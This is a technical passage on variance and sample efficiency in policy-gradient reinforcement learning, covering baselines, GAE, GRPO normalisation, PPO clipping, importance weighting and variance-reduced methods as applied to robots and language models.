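Reward-to-go reduces the variance only modestly. In the example that pays 1 at every step, the variance over 100 steps falls from $1{,}000{,}000\,C$ to about $338{,}000\,C$, roughly a third of its original value, but it still grows with the cube of the episode length. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) gives a bound for the discounted version of the reward-to-go estimator that is proportional to $r_{\max}^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to the episode length. Raising $\gamma$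 from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this bound a thousandfold. For a language model whose only reward comes after the last token, reward-to-go leaves the estimate unchanged, because every token comes before the reward.

A state-value baseline removes much more of the noise. It subtracts $V(s_t)$, the policy's expected return from state $s_t$, leaving only the difference between the actual return and that expectation. In the example with a reward of 1 at every step, $V$ equals the number of steps left, so the difference is always zero and the noise disappears.

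Because $z_t$ averages to zero, subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action it helps to score. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, state that a baseline for a language model may use the prompt and anything else that is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. Wei and colleagues, for example, computed baselines from a maths problem's reference answer, which was not given to the policy.

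The expected return is a good baseline but not always the best one. Minimising the average of $(R-b)^2\|z\|^2$ over $b$ gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|z\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|^2\big]},$$

an average that gives more weight to actions with a large $z$, which are usually the rare ones. In the earlier multiplication example, where the model answers correctly 10% of the time, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.27 without a baseline and 0.24 with the expected return of 0.1 as the baseline. The variance falls by only a fifth. With $b^* = 0.9$, every sample gives the exact gradient of 0.09. A real model has far too many parameters and possible responses for any one number to do this, but *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) applies the same kind of minimisation to each token of a long response.

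### Learned critics and generalised advantage estimation

$V$ is unknown for a real task, so PPO uses its critic's predictions instead. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) point out that the critic for a language model can be as large as the policy. Choi and colleagues estimate that this critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

Critics are also less accurate than their training curves suggest. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the critics of PPO and of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older method that limits the KL divergence of each update. On a simulated two-legged walker, the critic matched its training targets closely on new data but was off by about 50% from the policy's true expected returns. The targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions, so matching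 them closely does not guarantee accurate estimates of the returns.

Ilyas and colleagues compared gradient estimates that used the critic as a baseline, a nearly exact value function fitted to 5 million steps of the current policy's behaviour, or no baseline. At normal batch sizes, the nearly exact function reduced the variance a great deal and the critic only slightly. Even so, agents trained with the critic ended with almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without a baseline. A small improvement in the gradient may add up over thousands of updates, or the critic may help in some way other than reducing variance. They left both possibilities open.

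Subtracting a critic's prediction removes only noise that was predictable before the action. It does nothing about chance events afterwards. To reduce that noise too, an algorithm can cut the trajectory short and let the critic estimate the rest, which is known as bootstrapping. The shortest version looks one step ahead:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The one-step advantage estimate compares the critic's predictions before and after the action, so it includes randomness from only one step. But if the critic is wrong about $s_{t+1}$, the estimate is wrong on average. For example, if a critic predicts 0 for every position in noughts and crosses, every move except the last gets an advantage of zero, even the blunder that lost the game, and averaging over more games will not correct this.

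Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the one-step terms with weights that shrink at a rate set by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step estimate remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's predictions for later states cancel in the sum, leaving $G_t - V(s_t)$, which has no bias from bootstrapping. Values in between give less variance than $\lambda = 1$ but introduce some bias.

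The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends heavily on episode length. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.95, a common value in simulated robot control. With 20 steps to go, the actual return has a weight of $0.95^{19}$, or about 38%, in the advantage estimate. With 1,000 tokens to go, the weight is below $10^{-22}$, so the advantage of the first token depends almost entirely on the critic. One solution is to set $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the response length and $\alpha$ is a constant. The actual return then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of any long response, which is 14% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha = 1.5$.

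### Baselines that also depend on the action

Around 2017, several groups proposed baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. Subtracting such a baseline can bias the gradient estimate, so the estimator needs a second term to correct for it. These baselines could in principle remove noise that a state-value baseline cannot, and some reported reductions in variance reached a factor of a million.

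Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the gains reported for action-dependent baselines came from something other than the baselines. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, which arise because a batch contains only some of the possible states, one action in each state, and one continuation after each action. A perfect action-dependent baseline removes all the variance due to the choice of action but none from the other two sources.

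Tucker and colleagues measured the variance of gradient estimates on a simulated humanoid. With plain discounted returns and a state-value baseline, much more of the variance came from what happened after each action than from the choice of action, so an action-dependent baseline could remove little of it. With GAE, what happened afterward contributed less, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the action-dependent baselines they trained left about as much variance as trained state-value baselines, and both kinds left far more than their perfect versions.

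The published code for Q-Prop rescaled the main term of the estimator but not the correction, which biased the gradient. Without this bias, Q-Prop no longer outperformed TRPO. The reported reduction in variance of six orders of magnitude came from a comparison with a badly fitted critic, and adding an ordinary state-value baseline reduced the variance by a comparable amount. The same code fitted its baseline to each batch before using it on that batch. A flexible network fitted this way can match the returns so closely that no learning signal remains.

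Most critics' predictions did not account for the time left in an episode, although the remaining return is bound to be small near the end. Tucker and colleagues had the critic predict an average reward per step, multiplied this by the discounted time left, and added a second prediction as an offset. This much simpler change did better than the action-dependent baseline and added no bias. They did not rule out that action-dependent baselines could help in tasks where a single step can be disastrous, such as walking along a cliff edge, but the benchmarks they tested were not like that.

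### Group averages for language models

GRPO and similar methods replace the critic with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The simplest way is to average them. For response $i$ in a group of $G$, this leave-one-out baseline is

$$m_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

Given the prompt, the other responses are independent of response $i$, so using their mean reward $m_{-i}$ as the baseline adds no bias, but it does add noise. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, then in a group of $G$ responses the difference $r_i - m_{-i}$ has variance $\sigma^2 G/(G-1)$, which is double $\sigma^2$ when $G = 2$ and 14% above it when $G = 8$.

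GRPO subtracts the mean $\bar r$ of the whole group, including response $i$. This breaks the independence condition, but the damage is trivial, because

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - m_{-i}\big).$$

The average gradient shrinks by a fixed factor, 7/8 for groups of eight, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes what the algorithm optimises. Fakoor and colleagues note that the gradient becomes biased in general, since the divisor also depends on the reward of the response it rescales. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the divisor is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. GRPO therefore multiplies the prompt's gradient by about 2 when the model succeeds half the time, by 3.3 at a success rate of 10% and by 10 at 1%. The direction of each prompt's gradient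 stays correct, but very hard and very easy prompts count for more than they do in the average success rate, so training optimises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $J$. Some developers may want the extra weight on hard problems.

With graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse the direction of the average update. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1, and another scores 0 nine times out of ten and 20 the tenth time. The second has the higher average, 2 against 1, so following the true gradient would make it more likely. In groups of two, however, the division gives the higher-scoring answer the same positive advantage and the lower-scoring answer the same negative advantage, regardless of the difference in score. The second way of answering scores lower than the first in nine comparisons out of ten, so the average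 update makes it less likely.

The division also does not make an individual prompt's gradient more reliable. *SocialRL* (2026) notes that, for large groups, it rescales signal and noise by the same factor. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits the division.

Larger groups give a better baseline, but for a fixed number of responses they leave room for fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects. With $B$ responses in total and $m$ per prompt, the variance of the batch gradient is

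$$\frac{1}{B}\big(V_{\text{within}} + m\,V_{\text{between}}\big),$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ comes from differences among responses to the same prompt and $V_{\text{between}}$ from differences among prompts. They tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using baselines from eight earlier responses per prompt so that only the allocation varied. Eight responses to each prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

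That comparison ignores the computation needed to obtain the baselines. Choi and colleagues propose a method that samples two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the model's internal activations on the other, so that the independence condition holds. On training data from six domains, its gradients varied less than those of DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt.

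### How accurate the estimates are in practice

Ilyas and colleagues took policies from several points in PPO and TRPO training runs and estimated each policy's gradient ten times, using fresh data each time. They measured agreement between the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also compared the estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from up to 10 million state–action pairs.

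Standard implementations used about 2,000 state-action pairs per update. With that many pairs, gradient estimates agreed poorly with one another and with a nearly exact gradient. Sometimes their correlation with the nearly exact gradient was zero or negative. An accurate estimate required several times as much data. Agreement was worse on the humanoid than on the simpler walking and hopping tasks, and it got worse as training went on, although the agents were still far from the maximum reward. The 2,000 pairs also provide less information than 2,000 independent samples would, because the steps within a trajectory are not independent. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 2,000 pairs amount to two trajectories.

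The agents still improved. The gain from a small step of fixed length is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. In a network with 10,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so an estimate with a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. A step along that estimate gains about a tenth as much as a step along the exact gradient, so training takes correspondingly longer.

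The benefit of better gradient estimates is less clear. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) reports that an improved critic made 30 repeated gradient estimates agree more closely on the hopping task and also improved performance. But *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeated Ilyas and colleagues' measurement on a simulated reaching arm and found worse gradient estimates in the configurations that performed better. The configurations differed in how the policy controlled the arm, so the better-performing ones may have been easier to learn for other reasons.

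Wei and colleagues describe an estimator by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average and the true gradient, and bias can reduce it below 1. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single-trajectory estimate divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

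A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$, but no batch can raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping from a critic typically lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, so it should help most with small batches, where $\nu$ matters most. On a simulated running robot, values of $c$ and $\nu$ estimated from large batches predicted the cosine at six smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003.

When episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps, the noise scale of the group-average estimator rose from 144 to 4,032 on the running robot and from 13 to 533 on a simpler pendulum task. Episodes 40 times as long thus made the noise scale 28 and 41 times as large, roughly in line with the linear bound for a single final reward. At a noise scale of 4,032, an unbiased estimate from 64 trajectories has an expected cosine of about 0.125 with the true gradient.

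Direct measurements of this kind are rarer for language models. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured noise indirectly, using the length of the batch gradient, while training a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO. Noise adds to this length, and if the gradient were pure noise, its length would shrink as $B^{-0.5}$, where $B$ is the number of prompts per batch. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts, with eight responses each, the length fell in proportion to $B^{-0.468}$, so noise dominated throughout that range. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced the length to 0.823 of its previous value, compared with 0.707 for pure noise.

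If the true gradient had the same length in all the runs, the last figure implies a noise scale of about 3,700 prompts, or 30,000 responses. The same noise scale would give an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured exponent. By Wei and colleagues' formula, the gradient from a batch of 64 prompts would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the gradient that GRPO estimates. These estimates are rough because the runs had different learning rates and the reported lengths are medians.

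*GradAlign* (2026) found comparable noise in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its method selects training problems whose gradients point in a similar direction to the gradient on a validation set. The paper estimated these similarities twice, using new random responses the second time. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning is much less noisy at the same batch size.

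Wei and colleagues also tested whether critics help language models mainly with small batches, as their formula suggests. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems. With batches of 4 and 16 responses, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points on held-out benchmarks. With 1,024 and 4,096 responses, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO, and clearly beat the one that relied most on its critic.

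On longer tasks, in which a 4-billion-parameter model worked at a command line for up to 64 turns, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 trajectories, and the two tied at 2,048. Even with the added compute of training a critic, PPO with 128 trajectories per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. However, the command-line results come from a single training run per setting, and Wei and colleagues measured $c$ and $\nu$ only in the control tasks, so noise is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for the language-model results.

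## How many trajectories are needed and how far they can be reused

An algorithm can limit the effect of gradient noise by averaging more trajectories per update or by taking smaller steps, which requires more updates. Either way, training uses more trajectories. The total depends on how accurate the result must be and on whether old trajectories remain useful after the policy changes.

### Counting trajectories for REINFORCE

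Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, work out how many trajectories are needed to reach a modest goal, a policy at which the expected length of the gradient is at most $\varepsilon$. They assume that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. An update with the exact gradient and a step size of $1/L$ then raises $J$ by at least $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2L)$, which is at least $\varepsilon^2/(2L)$ as long as the gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$. The total gain cannot exceed the initial gap to the best return, $\Delta$, so the gradient must drop to $\varepsilon$ within about $2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ updates.

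Sampling noise takes back part of each gain. If the estimate from one trajectory has variance $\nu^2$ and the algorithm averages $m$ trajectories, the expected loss per update is at most $\nu^2/(2Lm)$. Averaging $m = 2\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories limits the loss to half the minimum gain, so the run needs twice as many updates as with exact gradients. The total number of trajectories is

$$\underbrace{\frac{4L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{updates}} \times \underbrace{\frac{2\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{trajectories per update}} = \frac{8L\Delta\nu^2}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

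With $L$, $\Delta$ and $\nu$ all equal to 1, reaching $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes 400 updates of 200 trajectories each, or 80,000 trajectories in all. Reaching $\varepsilon = 0.05$ takes 1,600 updates of 800 trajectories each, or 1.28 million. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the total by 16 because the number of updates and the number of trajectories per update both quadruple. If the total grew as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, halving $\varepsilon$ would multiply it by 8, and if it grew as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, by 4. *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient* (2021) derives the same two rates, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with exact gradients and about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories with sampled ones, under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs.

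The constants also depend strongly on trajectory length. With discounting, Paczolay and colleagues' bound grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. The bound is a worst case, and real problems may need far fewer trajectories. The guarantee also applies only to a policy picked at random from the run, not to the last one.

### A small gradient and a good policy

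In the three-action problem with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, a policy whose return was almost 1 below the best had a gradient norm of at most 0.0003. If REINFORCE started from this policy, it would meet its guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ without making any updates.

A guarantee about the return requires some form of gradient domination. Cesani and colleagues use a weak form,

$$J^* - J(\theta) \;\le\; \chi\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\| + \psi,$$

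where $\chi$ converts the length of the gradient into a gap in return, and $\psi$ leaves room for local optima that are almost as good as the best policy. If this holds with $\psi = 0$, REINFORCE reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories. The saving comes from the number of updates. A policy with a large gap must now have a large gradient, so the gap shrinks like $1/t$ and the run needs about $1/\varepsilon$ updates instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each update still needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

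The rates for reaching a small gradient and a small gap to the best return are not interchangeable, although papers often use the same symbol $\varepsilon$ for both. Paczolay and colleagues give the example of N-PG-IGT, which carries gradient information forward without importance weights. It needs about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return but $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ to bring the gradient down to $\varepsilon$.

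With a softmax policy, the three-action problem satisfies weak gradient domination only if $\psi$ is at least 1, and a policy that never plays the best action could then satisfy the guarantee.

In *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived guarantees about the return by assuming that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means that every change of the parameters alters the policy's choices. Softmax policies with separate logits violate this assumption because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the policy. The whole matrix also shrinks to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so the assumption rules out the nearly deterministic policies on which exact gradient ascent gets stuck for thousands of updates.

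### Why old trajectories lose their value

REINFORCE discards each trajectory after one update because the policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the current policy, and every update changes which trajectories that policy produces. Suppose a policy for noughts and crosses used to open in the centre in 30% of games and now does so in 60%. The old games contain half as many centre openings as new games would, so averaging over them gives too little weight to games that open there.

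An importance weight corrects for this. It is the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it:

$$\omega(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. If the policies differ only in how often they open in the centre, each old game with a centre opening gets a weight of 2 and every other game gets a weight of 4/7. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the current policy's gradient.

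The weight is a product over all steps, so small differences between the policies compound. If the current policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions, the trajectory's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. If it is 5% less likely to take each of them, the weight is about 0.006. Over 1,000 steps, the larger weight would be about $10^{21}$.

Most trajectories contain some actions that have become more likely and some that have become less likely, and these partly cancel. Suppose that at every step the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. The weights have an average of 1, and the average of their squares is $1.0025^H$. The effective sample size of $n$ weighted trajectories is

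$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{(\text{average weight})^2}{\text{average squared weight}},$$

which is roughly the number of fresh trajectories that would give an equally precise estimate. Here it is 78% of $n$ for trajectories of 100 steps, 8% for 1,000 steps and 0.7% for 2,000 steps. If the probabilities had moved by 10% instead of 5%, it would be 37% of $n$ at 100 steps and less than 0.01% at 1,000. Old data can therefore be nearly as good as new for a short task and almost worthless for a long one, even if the policy has changed equally little at each step.

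With continuous actions, the correction can fail even over a single step. Robot controllers often choose actions from a normal distribution, and Paczolay and colleagues give a formula for what happens when its standard deviation changes between the old policy and the new one. Increasing the standard deviation by 30% gives the importance weight a variance of 0.38, and increasing it by 40% gives 2.6. At 42% the variance is infinite, because the new policy takes extreme actions far more often than the old one. Most earlier proofs for algorithms that reuse data assumed an upper limit on this variance for every pair of policies.

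### How PPO reuses a batch

When PPO reuses a batch, it avoids the product altogether. It weights each action by its own ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and limits how much the algorithm can gain by changing that ratio. With a clip range $c$, often 0.2, the objective for one action with advantage $A$ is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big),$$

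where "clip" replaces any value outside the range by the nearest end of it. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 12% and is flat beyond that. For a negative advantage, it is flat once the probability falls below 8%. A flat objective has no gradient, so the token stops contributing.

Even with clipping, a token's probability can move further outside the range, because updates for other tokens change the same network weights. But if the probability of a token with a negative advantage has risen by more than 20%, that token's gradient is still active and pushes the probability back down.

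PPO's stability comes with bias in the gradient, which a larger batch does not remove. On the first step all ratios are 1, and the gradient is the same as without clipping. On later steps, the gradient leaves out every token that has reached its limit, and it doesn't account for changes in the probabilities of earlier tokens. If a model has become 1.2 times as likely to begin a proof by induction, everything it writes after such an opening should count 1.2 times as much, but PPO's weights omit that factor. The advantages are also out of date, since they describe how well the old policy would have continued.

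The clip range sets the balance between bias and noise, and the right value varies. Fakoor and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on maths problems using GRPO, which clips in the same way. With clip ranges of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average reward over the last five steps was 0.196, 0.467 and 0.514 respectively. The reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed little, staying between 0.241 and 0.268. These runs took only one step per batch, so no response came from an earlier version of the model. The ratios differed from 1 only because the generation and training software calculated slightly different probabilities.

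### Correcting an old gradient instead of discarding it

Variance-reduced methods keep the previous gradient estimate and use new trajectories to estimate how the gradient has changed since. A common form of the update is

$$v_{\text{new}} = \hat g(\theta_{\text{new}}) + (1-\alpha)\big[v_{\text{old}} - \hat g(\theta_{\text{old}})\big].$$

Here $v$ is the estimate that the algorithm follows, and $\hat g(\theta_{\text{new}})$ and $\hat g(\theta_{\text{old}})$ are estimates for the new and old policies from the same small batch, with importance weights where needed. At $\alpha = 1$, the updated $v$ is just $\hat g(\theta_{\text{new}})$. At $\alpha = 0$, it is the previous $v$ plus the difference $\hat g(\theta_{\text{new}}) - \hat g(\theta_{\text{old}})$.

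This difference contains little noise if the two policies are similar, because the same lucky or unlucky trajectories affect both terms. Consider again the two actions with rewards of 101 and 100, and suppose that an update raises the better action's probability from 30% to 31%. A fresh one-sample estimate of the gradient on its logit has a standard deviation of about 47. The estimated change in the gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.85. (A baseline would remove most of the noise in this example by itself, but an algorithm can use both.)

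Each correction adds a small error, and at $\alpha = 0$ these errors accumulate. PAGE-PG, one of these methods, therefore computes a new estimate from a large batch at random intervals. Another, STORM-PG, uses a positive $\alpha$ so that old errors fade gradually.

To avoid the unlimited importance weights of earlier methods, Paczolay and colleagues draw each trajectory in a small batch from either the new policy or the previous one, with equal probability. They weight each trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its average probability under the two policies. A trajectory that is 131 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one gets a weight of $131/66$, or 1.98, and no weight can exceed 2. To run the previous policy again, the algorithm only has to store its parameters. These methods reuse the old gradient estimate but still collect new trajectories for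 every update.

Paczolay and colleagues proved that their method, DEF-PG, reaches a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories. It takes shorter steps than REINFORCE, so it needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ updates instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, but each update uses only about two trajectories on average. If all the constants in their theorem equal 1, DEF-PG needs 44,000 trajectories at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, against 80,000 for REINFORCE. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the totals are 42 million and 800 million, so the advantage is modest unless $\varepsilon$ is small.

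### The best possible rates

*Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (Papini, Metelli and Restelli, 2024) stated that no method could improve on $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for reaching a small gradient. The 2026 version of this work limits that claim. Its lower bounds apply to a black-box setting in which the algorithm receives the rewards and the gradients of the log-probabilities, but not the situations or the actions, and in which the rewards may depend directly on the policy's parameters. In that setting, the best possible rate is $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for algorithms that test one policy at a time and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for those that can compare two policies under the same random events. Nobody has proved the same limits for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the algorithm observes the whole trajectory.

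The theory is more complete for nearly optimal policies. Cesani and colleagues proved that a family of variance-reduced methods, including versions of PAGE-PG and STORM-PG with bounded weights, needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories to bring the expected gap of the run's last policy down to $\psi + \varepsilon$. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than $\varepsilon^{-2}$ on every problem that satisfies their assumptions.

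The lower bound uses two problems that differ only in which of two actions is slightly more likely to keep the trajectory in a rewarding state. If choosing the wrong action lowers the return by about $\varepsilon$, the two actions' probabilities of keeping it there differ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Telling the two problems apart is like detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes a number of tosses proportional to one over the square of the bias.

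| Method | What is at most ε | Trajectories, in order of magnitude | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Length of the gradient | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| Variance-reduced | Length of the gradient | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| REINFORCE, with gradient domination | Gap to the best return | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| Variance-reduced, with gradient domination | Gap to the best return | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

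These rates describe how the number of trajectories needed grows, but give little indication of how large it is. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Cesani and colleagues' lower bound is only four trajectories. Their upper bound contains the factor $\chi^3/(1-\gamma)^4$. If the probability of the best action under a softmax policy for a bandit never fell below 1%, $\chi$ could be 100, making $\chi^3$ a million. The bounds also depend differently on trajectory length, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ this difference alone separates them by a factor of 10,000.

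Besides gradient domination, the theorem requires the gradient of the log-probability to have bounded length across all actions and to change gradually with the parameters. Softmax policies can satisfy the bound, but Paczolay and colleagues note that policies with normally distributed actions generally do not.

### Results in experiments

Cesani and colleagues tested their methods on balancing a pole and on three simulated robots, with five runs for each method. They compared these methods with N-PG-IGT and GPOMDP, a form of REINFORCE that uses reward-to-go. The version of STORM-PG with bounded weights did best overall. The table gives the average return over training, with standard errors.

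| Task | GPOMDP | N-PG-IGT | STORM-PG with bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 396 ± 35 | 380 ± 39 | 482 ± 8 |
| Swimming | 24 ± 6 | 26 ± 1 | 41 ± 8 |
| Running | 13 ± 30 | 88 ± 23 | 106 ± 52 |
| Hopping | 202 ± 22 | 369 ± 24 | 370 ± 90 |

The lead over GPOMDP is more than twice its standard error only in pole balancing, and N-PG-IGT did equally well in hopping. The version of PAGE-PG with bounded weights has the same theoretical rate as STORM-PG, but its results were close to GPOMDP's on all four tasks.

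The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the theory explains the gains. The proof requires an $\alpha$ proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which keeps nearly all of the old estimate. In practice $\alpha = 0.9$ worked best, which keeps only a tenth of the correction, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the algorithm failed to learn to balance the pole. The theorem also generally excludes policies with normally distributed actions, which the robots used. Batch size may explain part of STORM-PG's lead. The small batches contained 5 to 16 trajectories and the large ones 50 to 256. If GPOMDP used the large batches, as in the theoretical description, STORM-PG made at least ten times as many updates from the same data.

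Paczolay and colleagues say that earlier work on variance reduction improved only modestly on REINFORCE. These results do not justify replacing PPO, which Cesani and colleagues did not include in their comparison. They name PPO and GRPO as the methods behind the successes of reinforcement learning in language models. Their method must store two sets of policy parameters and evaluate trajectories under both, which would take a lot of memory and computation for a large model. Their theory also does not cover the adaptive optimisers that deep reinforcement learning relies on.

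### Stale responses in language-model training

Language-model training produces old data in two ways. An algorithm may take several steps on each batch, as PPO does. In asynchronous training, some chips generate responses continuously while others update the model, so the policy that generated a response may be several updates old by the time the trainer uses it. Waiting for fresh responses would leave expensive hardware idle.

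Fakoor and colleagues (2026) adapted P3O, which sets its limits from the current batch instead of using a fixed clip range. It calculates the effective sample size of the per-token ratios $\rho_t$ as a fraction $e$ of the number of tokens. Each token's gradient is weighted by the smaller of $\rho_t$ and $e$, and a penalty of strength $1-e$ pulls the policy back towards the one that generated the data. If all the ratios are 1, the update equals GRPO's. As the ratios spread out, $e$ falls, which lowers the cap on the weights and strengthens the penalty, but no token loses its gradient entirely.

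Per-token ratios can make a batch look more on-policy than it is. In the earlier example, where each choice had moved by 5%, $e$ would be 0.9975 at any length, but the effective sample size of whole responses would be only 8% at 1,000 tokens. P3O avoids the noise that comes from multiplying the ratios across a whole response, but it has the same kind of bias as PPO.

In their one test with stale responses, Fakoor and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model asynchronously on grade-school maths problems. They compared P3O with a version of GRPO that corrects separately for the age of the data. GRPO was ahead in the middle of training, and P3O was ahead at 22 of the last 23 steps. Both methods learned from stale responses, but each was run only once, so the difference between them could be chance.

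Their clearest result comes from training on responses that were new but generated by a slightly different model. Developers often generate text with 8-bit numbers to save time and train with 16-bit numbers, which shifts the probability of every token a little. On an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO and P3O both reached a reward of about 0.55 at step 16. GRPO then fell below its starting reward by step 22 and below 0.1 by step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 until step 35. At step 30, the GRPO model did worse than the untrained model on all five maths benchmarks. However, this GRPO run did not correct for the mismatch, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained normally with both methods.

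P3O did not need a clip range, but GRPO with a well-chosen one performed at least as well. In the comparison of clip ranges, P3O's final reward was 0.510, just below the 0.514 that GRPO reached with a range of 0.6. That GRPO model also scored higher than P3O on every benchmark when the models could write up to 16,384 tokens.

Fakoor and colleagues also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. At a temperature of 1.2, GRPO's reward collapsed from 0.567 to 0.199 within two steps, while P3O's did not collapse. At 0.6, both collapsed. The software recorded each token's probability before applying the temperature, so the ratios did not reflect the change and P3O could not measure how far the data had drifted from the policy.

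## Why training can settle on a suboptimal policy

Gradient domination rules out bad stationary points by assumption. Without it, a run can stop improving at a poor policy no matter how many trajectories it uses. Sampled updates may commit the policy to one action before it has tried the others enough. The policy may also never reach situations where it could earn a reward. And when the same parameters control several choices, the objective can have true local optima where even exact gradient ascent gets stuck.

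### Early commitment

Suppose that a policy tries the best action with probability one half, and that this probability halves each time the policy picks something else. The probability that the policy never tries the best action is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

The first few trials mostly decide the outcome. About 30% of runs miss five times in a row, and 97% of those keep missing forever.

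Now suppose that the probability at trial $t$ is $1/(t+1)$ as long as the policy keeps missing. It also starts at one half and tends to zero, but the chance of missing $n$ times in a row is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The probability that the policy has not yet tried the best action tends to zero as the number of trials grows, so the policy is certain to try it eventually. But in one run in a hundred, the policy has still not tried it after 99 trials, and the average number of trials before it does is infinite.

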